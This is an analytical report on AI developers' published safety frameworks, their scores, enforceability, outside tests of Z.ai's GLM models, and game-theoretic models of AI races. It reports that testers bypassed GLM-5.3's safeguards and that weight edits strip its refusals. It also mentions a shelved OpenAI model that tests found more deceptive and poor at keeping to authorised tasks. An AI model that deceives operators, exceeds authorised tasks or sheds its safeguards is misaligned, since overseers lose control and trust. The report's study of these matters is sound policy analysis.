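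A developer could fairly object to being marked against nuclear power, an industry with decades of accidents and near misses to learn from. The assessors accept that their benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in a young field, so the comparison between companies matters more than how far each falls short of 100 per cent. The scores confirm that a framework can cover a topic without committing the company to anything. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's frameworks contain all nine elements METR looked for, yet they score 20 and 18 per cent.

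The scores have other limits. A company earns credit for having a threshold, even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The assessors disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company has since rewritten the policy and weakened its promise to pause, so the score is a poor guide to the current text.

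### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in July 2026, including four that have no framework. It used 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The experts included Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Yi Zeng, who had called at Seoul for comparable thresholds. They chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

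| Developer | Published framework | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | No | F |

These grades broadly match SaferAI's ranking, but the two assessments are not fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for this domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although its own reviewers decided the grades. The reviewers disagreed with SaferAI in some places. For example, they placed Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI's table puts Meta a point ahead because Meta's framework goes into more detail about how a catastrophe could happen.

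Z.ai and Alibaba have no frameworks, but the reviewers gave them a small amount of credit for having dedicated safety teams. Alibaba divides the work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, and Z.ai has some arrangements for responding to incidents. Companies without a framework could also gain a little by signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Signing can't have counted for much, because Mistral signed at Seoul and still got an F. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the rules they operate under, so a D- is weak evidence that Z.ai or Alibaba has chosen to be careful.

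A company with good private practices could still get a D-, because the grade is based on public evidence. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor safety. For example, it cannot see how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, and it has to assume that official reports are true. It would not have given credit for any framework that Mistral has filed with the European AI Office or any tests that DeepSeek has submitted to Chinese regulators.

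The institute tried to reduce this problem by briefing the reviewers on Chinese regulation, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American habits of disclosure. It also sent every company a survey, in which they could describe precautions they had never published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

### One threshold in four frameworks

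The best threshold to compare is the one for help with biological weapons, because most frameworks include it and companies broadly agree about the danger. The table paraphrases the policies of three American developers and one from the United Arab Emirates. The Google DeepMind entry uses version 3.0 of the company's framework, from September 2025.

| Developer | Who receives the help | What the model must be able to do | What the company does then |
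|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential | Strengthens safeguards and explains in a risk report whether the benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic technical training | Give them meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Puts sufficient safeguards in place before release |
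| Google DeepMind | People or groups with low to medium resources | Help them enough to add to the expected harm, at a severe scale, in the company's reference scenarios | Makes a safety case, an argued claim that the risk is acceptable, with safeguards it "may include" |
| G42 | Someone with introductory experience of biology | Enable that person to develop a biological weapon | Applies security and deployment measures set for that level of capability |

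All four companies worry that a chatbot could turn an amateur into a competent weapon-maker. They could still disagree about whether a given model had reached that threshold, partly because they compare its help with different baselines. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2025 policy judged its safeguards by whether they let people do more harm than they could with "other available tools", without specifying a date.

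Suppose the developer of the fictional Heron runs a larger trial. Ten per cent of novices draw up a workable plan using the tools of 2021, 40 per cent do so with a free open-weight model from 2026, and 45 per cent with Heron. Heron adds 35 percentage points over the 2021 tools, so by that measure it has probably crossed the threshold. But it adds only five over the free model, and a developer could argue that releasing it makes little difference. If the baseline is what anyone can already download, each capable open-weight model released anywhere relaxes the standard for every other developer. Two companies with similar published thresholds but different baselines could therefore be applying different standards within a year.

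None of the four attaches a number to its threshold. OpenAI doesn't say how much help is "meaningful", and Stelling and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for leaving "severe harm" undefined. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for quantitative thresholds of any kind. xAI does quantify the harm it wants to avoid, as more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but those figures don't establish which test result should stop a release.

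The most direct way to test whether a model helps novices is to run a controlled trial with people. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had done so for the flagship models it assessed. Companies rely instead on question sets and expert judgement, which are cheaper and faster but leave them more room to interpret the results. OpenAI partly makes up for this by assuming the worst in doubtful cases, and has been stricter than its threshold alone suggests.

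### Which promises an outsider could catch a company breaking

Outsiders can establish a breach of very few promises, because the rest either concern actions that outsiders can't see or let the company choose whether to act.

| Promise | Could an outsider show that the company broke it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months | Yes, by checking the dates |
| xAI will share the results of its evaluations | Yes, if it releases a model without them |
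| G42 will have an external audit of its compliance every year | Only if G42 says when each audit took place |
| Naver will evaluate its models every three months, or when performance grows sixfold | Only if Naver publishes its test dates and measurements |
| OpenAI will put sufficient safeguards in place before releasing a "High" model | Partly. The release is public, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient |
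| Google DeepMind's safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary" | No |
| xAI "may" shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" | No |

Most of the promises that outsiders can check are about paperwork. Promises to halt development matter more to a foreign government, but companies word them less firmly. When Stelling and colleagues graded companies on this commitment, the highest mark was 50 per cent, which four companies received. OpenAI, one of the four, says it will halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards, but it doesn't commit to withdrawing a model already in use.

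Meta's promise to stop applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the company's catastrophic scenarios. Once any other developer has released a model with the same ability, Meta's model no longer meets that condition, and Meta could continue without breaking its promise. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, so a breach by one can reduce what the others have to do.

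It is often unclear who inside a company could enforce its promises. OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group and can reject its recommendations, although the board of directors may reverse their decisions. Overruling the group would therefore not breach the framework, even if it gave outsiders good reason to worry. The institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a model independently of its executives. Only Anthropic describes in any detail an executive post devoted to overseeing its framework.

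Companies have reasons to avoid precise commitments. Tests for dangerous capabilities are immature, and a limit that seems sensible today could look absurd after the next generation of models. A firm promise also creates legal risk in California. A company can reduce these problems by setting numerical limits for one generation of models at a time and publishing its reasons for any change. For example, it could promise not to release a model if more than 1 per cent of attempted attacks get past its safeguards in an outside firm's tests. Even if that limit turned out to be a bad one, it would be clear whether the company had kept to it.

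### How companies have behaved

The oldest evidence comes from commitments that preceded almost all the frameworks. Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

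Those zeros mean that the researchers found no public evidence that the eleven companies protected their weights. The companies may still have protected them. Disclosing security measures is awkward but possible. Amazon's framework devotes nearly three pages to security and names the encryption standards the company uses, which earned it SaferAI's highest mark for security measures. The study that gave the zeros is now mainly of historical interest, since the companies made their promises to an earlier administration and have changed a lot since 2023.

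xAI's record is worse. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. The draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. In August, xAI published the final version without those thresholds. Since the earlier document was only a draft, xAI can say that it never broke a binding threshold. But anyone who had relied on the draft to predict what the company would do with a model like Grok 4 would have been wrong.

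In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards meant to stop such a model from deceiving its operators or acting against their wishes. OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If the group was right, OpenAI broke its own framework and therefore violated SB 53.

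OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law. This is a plausible account of what OpenAI meant, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer opportunities to do harm. It is less convincing as a reading of the text, because adding a condition after the release in effect rewrites the promise. The alleged breach has not been proven.

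The case also shows why counting accusations would be a bad way to compare companies. The watchdog could make its argument because OpenAI had stated which safeguards go with which capability level. Nobody could bring the same complaint against Cohere, whose framework does not link safeguards to capability levels, or against Mistral, which has no framework.

The best evidence in favour of a company that has published a framework also concerns OpenAI. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Delaying a flagship product is expensive, so the decision is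 much stronger evidence of restraint than anything written in a framework.

It is harder to say how much credit the framework deserves. The April 2025 version lists qualities OpenAI wants in a model it cannot fully trust, but gives no maximum rate of deception above which OpenAI would cancel a release, so a reader could not have predicted the decision from the test scores. OpenAI may have followed internal standards stricter or more specific than the published ones. If so, its framework understates its caution, and a foreign rival that wanted to match it would not know what to copy.

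Companies that publish frameworks also do things that no framework forbids but that a cautious reader might not expect. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished testing its model only "after some period of broad internal use". By then, the model might already have caused harm inside the company, such as by sabotaging research or helping an employee steal secrets. OpenAI was the only one of the nine companies to disclose how its outside tests relate to internal use, so the other companies' practices may be no better.

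### Outside tests of Z.ai's models

Outside testers can examine a model whether or not its developer has a framework. They have examined Z.ai's GLM models more closely than the models of most other developers without a framework, because the GLM models are capable and anyone can download them.

SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by a few months in cybersecurity and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible military uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

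The American government's testers at CAISI reached a milder conclusion. Their *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's safeguards and security "mixed", and found that it blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did. SaferAI's result probably differs because it used different questions, and the difference is a reason not to treat "refused nothing" as a general description of the model. The testers largely agreed on capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, put it four to seven months behind the best closed models.

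GLM-5.3 followed in August, after a short delay for safety work. Baptista and Chen reported at the time that Z.ai had promised to keep the model's most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Anthropic then published its own tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the approach, and report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

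The capability results explain the concern. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack on part of Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. With so few successes, the difference between 12 and 14 per cent could easily be chance. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention.

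Anthropic is a direct competitor and has an interest in these findings, which make a free rival look dangerous. It sells access to closed models, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has also argued publicly that giving everyone powerful models may help attackers more than defenders.

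Other testers' findings support the parts about capability. On 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic published, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and estimated that it was about four months behind the American frontier. CAISI isn't neutral either, since it belongs to a government that is competing with China. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks (The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

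The finding about safeguards needs more careful reading, because the top of the range that Fasano and colleagues reported compares an open model with a closed one. Tom's Hardware reports that the unmodified GLM-5.3 refuses openly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models. But altering its weights can remove most of these refusals. On two of three sets of harmful requests, Kumari reports refusal rates above 90 per cent for the released model, and about 3 and 2 per cent for a copy with altered weights. Outside developers published altered copies within days of the release. Nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights, because Anthropic doesn't release them.

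The GLM results are therefore poor evidence about the effect of frameworks. Users could have removed the safeguards just as easily if Z.ai had published a strong framework and still released the weights. A framework would have made a difference before release, by committing Z.ai to withhold the weights if tests showed that users could remove the safeguards. To separate the effect of a framework from that of open weights, researchers would need to use the same methods to test an open-weight model of similar capability from a company that publishes a framework, such as Meta's Llama.

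Government testers also found the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 inadequate, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to Z.ai. CAISI reports that the model outperformed GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary cyber tests. But Moonshot also releases its weights and has no known framework, so we can't tell from its case whether releasing weights or lacking a framework matters more.

The practical harm is also uncertain. According to Donweb's *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly blamed a serious attack on GLM-5.3 in the six weeks since its release. He took this as a reason not to ban open models. The absence of such reports is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, since victims rarely learn which model an attacker used and serious intrusions can take months to discover.

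### How well publication predicts safer practice

The July index allows a rough comparison of companies with and without frameworks, because it also graded them on other things. The table shows the average grades of the five companies that have published frameworks and the four that have not, using the Future of Life Institute's scale, on which an A is worth 4, a C 2 and an F 0.

| Domain | Five publishers | Four non-publishers | Difference |
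|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Publishers do far better on risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies have run on their current models. All four non-publishers got an F, and no publisher did. Part of the difference arises because companies get no credit for tests they keep secret. But reviewers also credited the leading companies with serious work, including outside testing and payments to people who find flaws.

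The difference between the scores of companies that publish frameworks and those that don't is smallest for current harms, the one domain that focuses on results rather than procedures. It covers safety benchmarks, how well safeguards hold up, and known incidents. Without Anthropic, the publishers' average would be only about 0.15 higher than the non-publishers'. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, better than Meta's D- and xAI's F, even though Meta and xAI have frameworks. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, and Meta over child safety on its services.

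Frameworks are not designed to prevent harms of that kind, so the weak relationship doesn't prove that they fail at their purpose. Preventing a biological attack might require quite different qualities from protecting children, and there is no good measure of how well anyone prevents such attacks, because the disasters that frameworks address have not happened. Companies with hundreds of millions of users also have more incidents to report, which counts against Meta. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of publishing from those of money, nationality and regulation. The ones that publish frameworks are all American, and most are much richer than Z.ai or Mistral.

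A published framework is good evidence that a company tests for severe risks and will disclose some of what it finds. It is weak evidence that the company's models are safe to use, and even weaker evidence that the company will stop when a test goes badly. The quality of the framework is also some evidence of the quality of the testing, since Anthropic and OpenAI lead the five companies on both and xAI comes last on both. For judging a particular model, an independent test such as CAISI's is more useful than knowing whether the developer has a framework. But a framework could show what the developer will do with its next model, which such a test can't, if companies were willing to write down what result would make them stop.

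## What can be inferred when a developer publishes nothing

As of early December 2026, no safety framework from Mistral or any leading Chinese developer had been found. Much of the concern about such gaps rests on the inference that a company with good safeguards would want everyone to know about them, so a company that publishes nothing probably has poor ones. This inference is valid only under certain conditions, which hold better in the United States than in China.

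### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may state only a minimum or say nothing, but can't lie because the buyer can count them afterwards. A seller with 100 apples says so to get the highest price. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 gains by speaking too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only a seller with an empty box has nothing to gain. Buyers therefore take silence to mean an empty box. Economists call this process unraveling.

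Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hold back facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", or assuming that any fact held back is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom also found that if the buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may report only the most favourable ones. A company could select results for a system card in the same way, since readers can't tell which tests it left out.

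The argument holds only if the audience can check the company's claims and disclosure has little downside for the company. The audience must also know that the company has something to disclose and notice when the company doesn't disclose it.

People may fail to infer bad news from silence even when the inference is justified. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and tended to withhold it when it was less so. The people on the receiving end were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Governments get almost no feedback about catastrophic AI risk, because the catastrophes have not happened. Silence may therefore harm a developer less than disclosure theory predicts.

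### Whether the conditions hold in the United States and China

Safety frameworks contain some claims that anyone can check and others that are hard to verify. Grossman illustrated the difference with the weight of a diamond and a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A promise to publish test results is like the first, while OpenAI's promise of "sufficient" safeguards is closer to the second. American law makes such claims somewhat more credible, since California penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. China has no equivalent rule.

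Anyone can download and test open-weight Chinese models, which makes them easier to check in one respect. But outsiders can't test a promise to withhold a future model, which is the most valuable part of a framework. Unraveling, in which observers treat silence as a sign of bad news, works on facts that already exist, like the number of apples in a box. A promise distinguishes a careful company from a careless one only if there is a penalty for breaking it. Otherwise, a careless Chinese developer could copy a careful one's framework word for word. The careful developer then has less to gain from publishing, so its silence is weaker evidence against it.

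Writing a safety framework takes few resources in any country, but being bound by one can expose an American company to fines or prevent a Chinese company from releasing its model weights. Careful and careless companies both face these consequences, so either might publish nothing, though large American developers can now be penalized for that too.

The United States and China differ most in whether audiences expect developers to publish a framework. Large American developers have to publish one, while Chinese regulators don't ask for one. But Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul Commitments, so their silence should be more informative than that of DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed. Mistral also signed, so the same applies to its silence, although it may have sent a framework to the European AI Office.

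A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants, a possibility that Bond and Zeng (2018) explore. For example, a strict threshold might reassure the US government but worry customers who build products on a developer's free models. Bond and Zeng also cite a finding that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those with slightly lower ratings did so to stand out from the rest. AI developers don't seem to follow this pattern, since Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest-graded frameworks and disclose the most.

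A developer that publishes nothing may have no results to hide because it has run no tests. In most markets this would be an innocent explanation, but it is hardly reassuring for a frontier model, because nobody knows whether untested safeguards work.

### How much silence should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an inference from silence depends on expectations. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a developer's safeguards are adequate, and then learns that the developer has published nothing.

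| | Where people expect publication | Where they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with adequate safeguards that publish | 90% | 10% |
| Developers with inadequate safeguards that publish | 50% | 2% |
| Probability of adequate safeguards, before looking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability after finding nothing published | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Probability after finding a framework | 0.64 | 0.83 |

An example with 100 developers that have adequate safeguards and 100 that don't shows where the 0.17 comes from. Where people expect publication, 10 of the adequate developers and 50 of the inadequate ones are silent, so the probability that a silent developer is adequate is 10 out of 60, or 0.17. Where people don't expect publication, 90 adequate and 98 inadequate developers are silent, so the probability is 90 out of 188, or 0.48. Nearly every developer is silent there, so silence is almost no evidence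 about any one company. An official who judged a Chinese developer by American expectations would estimate 0.17 when the evidence supported 0.48.

More hopefully, the last row implies that a framework is stronger evidence where few companies publish. The first serious one from a leading Chinese developer could therefore do more for that company's reputation than another American framework would for its developer's. This assumes that careless companies rarely publish unless required to. If they published 10 per cent of the time, as the careful ones do in that row, a framework would leave the probability at 0.5.

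Legal duties to publish weaken the evidence in a similar way. If a law led 99 per cent of adequate developers and 97 per cent of inadequate ones to publish, finding a framework would raise the probability that a developer is adequate only from 0.5 to 0.505. Large American developers are now probably closer to this case than to the table's first column, so a reader learns more from the contents of their frameworks than from their existence.

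Direct evidence about safeguards should outweigh any inference from a developer's silence. For example, outside testers have repeatedly bypassed the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and their results are far more informative about that model than the lack of a framework.

### When the belief should change what a rival does

Suppose two developers, or two countries, must each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives one side's payoffs, which are again invented. The other side's payoffs are the same.

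| Own choice | If the rival restrains itself | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will do the same. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. The expected payoff is 4*p* for restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for racing. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. The threshold is high because a side that holds back alone gets nothing.

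To apply this to the earlier example, assume that developers with adequate safeguards restrain themselves and the others race. An official who starts with a 0.5 probability that a foreign developer has adequate safeguards is already below the threshold and would race, so the developer's silence doesn't change the decision. A framework from a country where few companies publish would raise the probability to 0.83 and make restraint worthwhile.

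A more trusting official might start at 0.7. Silence would lower that estimate only to 0.68 where nobody expects developers to publish, which is still just enough for restraint, but to 0.32 where people do expect it, which is too low. An official who judged a Chinese developer's silence by American standards could therefore start a race that neither side wanted.

The assumption behind these figures is generous, because a company can have excellent filters on its current model and still train the next one as fast as possible. A framework that sets firm conditions for halting development is much better evidence of restraint than one that only describes safeguards.

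If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 3 to 5, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The expected payoff from racing is then 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds the 4*p* from restraint at every probability. Even if the rival is certain to hold back, racing yields 5 and restraint yields 4. Disclosure can change only *p*, so although it matters in the assurance game, it can't make restraint the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Doing that would require changing the payoffs, for instance through penalties for racing.

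Which game applies depends on how much the winner gains and how dangerous racing is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that choose between pausing completely and racing towards superintelligence, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The advantage of winning can range from nothing to a winner-takes-all prize. A large prize and a small risk bring the payoffs closer to a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is large enough, a moratorium can be in each government's own interest.

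Some AI leaders describe their position as an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer wanted to know if Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, would support a pause provided that all his competitors joined it, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are weak evidence, since a company that planned to exploit a rival's pause would say the same. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies the logic to the two countries' governments, arguing that Beijing would have every reason to defect if it restrained its developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly advancing.

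Real developers can also watch each other and respond, which a model with a single choice leaves out. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. The paper compares two outcomes, racing and pacing (keeping level with safety research). When the danger is low, only racing is stable; when it is moderate, both are stable; and when it is high, pacing is stable but all-out racing is not.

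They then suppose that each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, a delay that a firm could use to build a secret lead. If safety research advances at half a firm's top speed, six months of secrecy gives a firm that cheats a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If the danger is low, pacing fails however short the delay. If it is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, and if it is high, pacing can last whatever the delay. The threat of a renewed race can thus deter a firm from cheating even when it would gain in the short run, provided that its rival finds out soon enough.

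### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Older models give a less comfortable result about transparency. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

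For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, each additional piece of knowledge makes disaster more likely. A strong team that knows only its own capability can be careful, because it will probably win anyway. Once it learns that a rival is just behind, it cuts safety to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In the second row, the teams are less hostile and capability matters less, so knowing about each other makes them safer than knowing only about themselves, though knowing nothing would be safer still.

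*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. It adds a measure of "decisiveness", the extent to which a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. In the model, when capabilities are public knowledge, rivals that are far apart compete less, but rivals that are close cut safety to win. In the main illustration, public knowledge is safer than each team knowing only its own capabilities when decisiveness is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a team about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

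The warning from Armstrong and colleagues therefore applies mainly to races between hostile rivals in which a slight lead decides the outcome. AI development has not been like that so far. Several companies sell models of similar ability, and none has shut the others out. But the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American models. If AI that improves itself made a lead of a few months decisive, learning how close the race was could become dangerous.

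Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that the Soviet Union was closer than it had thought. President Eisenhower gave the American programme a higher priority, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without setting off a race with its rivals.

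The missile race of the same period shows the danger of claims that nobody can check. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases can't confirm it. But the missile case suggests that verified information might have calmed a race that boasts and secrecy made worse. Believing that one is losing can be harmful whether or not it is true. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led to less safe choices.

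Faster news that a rival has stopped can make a firm either more or less likely to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm suspects that the other may be unreasonable, a type that never stops. If news travels slowly, two reasonable firms may both stop at an agreed time, because they would lose too much by waiting for confirmation. Faster news reduces that loss, so each firm is tempted to let the other stop first. In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is reasonable. The firms no longer stop together when the average delay in news falls below about 2.3 units of time, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.6. Between those values, Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms always race. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than no improvement.

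### Disclosing safeguards and disclosing capability

Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. model the dangers of revealing capability, meaning how close a team is to winning. Their models do not cover the effects of a team publishing rules that bind its own conduct. They are therefore poor arguments against safety frameworks, whose main purpose is to state which precautions a developer will take and when it will stop.

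Publishing safeguards still carries some risk in a close race. Suppose a leader with a capability of 1.5 proves that it will take every precaution, which reduces its score to 0.5 under the scoring rule of Armstrong and colleagues. A bitter rival with a capability of 1.2 could then win with a safety level just below 0.7, and it would know from the leader's proof exactly how much safety it needs to give up. Rivals therefore have a reason to make such commitments together and to have some way of catching a side that breaks them.

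One announcement can reveal both safeguards and capability. When OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it told competitors how capable the model was and which safeguards it would need. Companies can often disclose the two separately. For example, a developer could publish a numerical limit on how many attacks may get past a model's safeguards without revealing how powerful its unreleased models are. It could show details of those models to an outside evaluator, who would confirm that it was keeping to the limit.

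Chinese developers that release their weights reveal how capable their models are, but not what result would make them stop. Rivals can see that the race is close and have little evidence of restraint, which is dangerous if a small lead is decisive. American developers publish more about when they would stop, but they often keep their most capable models internal for a time. By the reasoning of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that delay also makes restraint harder to sustain, because a Chinese rival can't tell whether an American company that claims to be pacing itself is building a lead in private.

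## When a company or country can justify acting alone

A unilateral measure is a restraint that one company or country adopts regardless of what others do. Anthropic built its first safety framework around such a measure, a promise to pause. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer that stopped alone could leave the world less safe. In November it still chose to delay its next model alone. The case for acting alone depends on who would catch up during the delay and what the company can learn about those rivals beforehand.

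### The old promise to pause and its escape clause

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By the time of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the exception also covered ordinary competition. If another developer put the world at serious risk by passing a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

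To use that clause honestly, Anthropic needed to know how capable a rival's model was and what safeguards the rival had. If the rival had published no framework, Anthropic could easily have claimed that the rival's safeguards were weak but would have struggled to prove it.

Anthropic had also loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequency over quality. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to define the fourth level by then, including the tests that would give early warning of it. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. The company later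 added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the warning tests were still missing.

### The argument for dropping the promise

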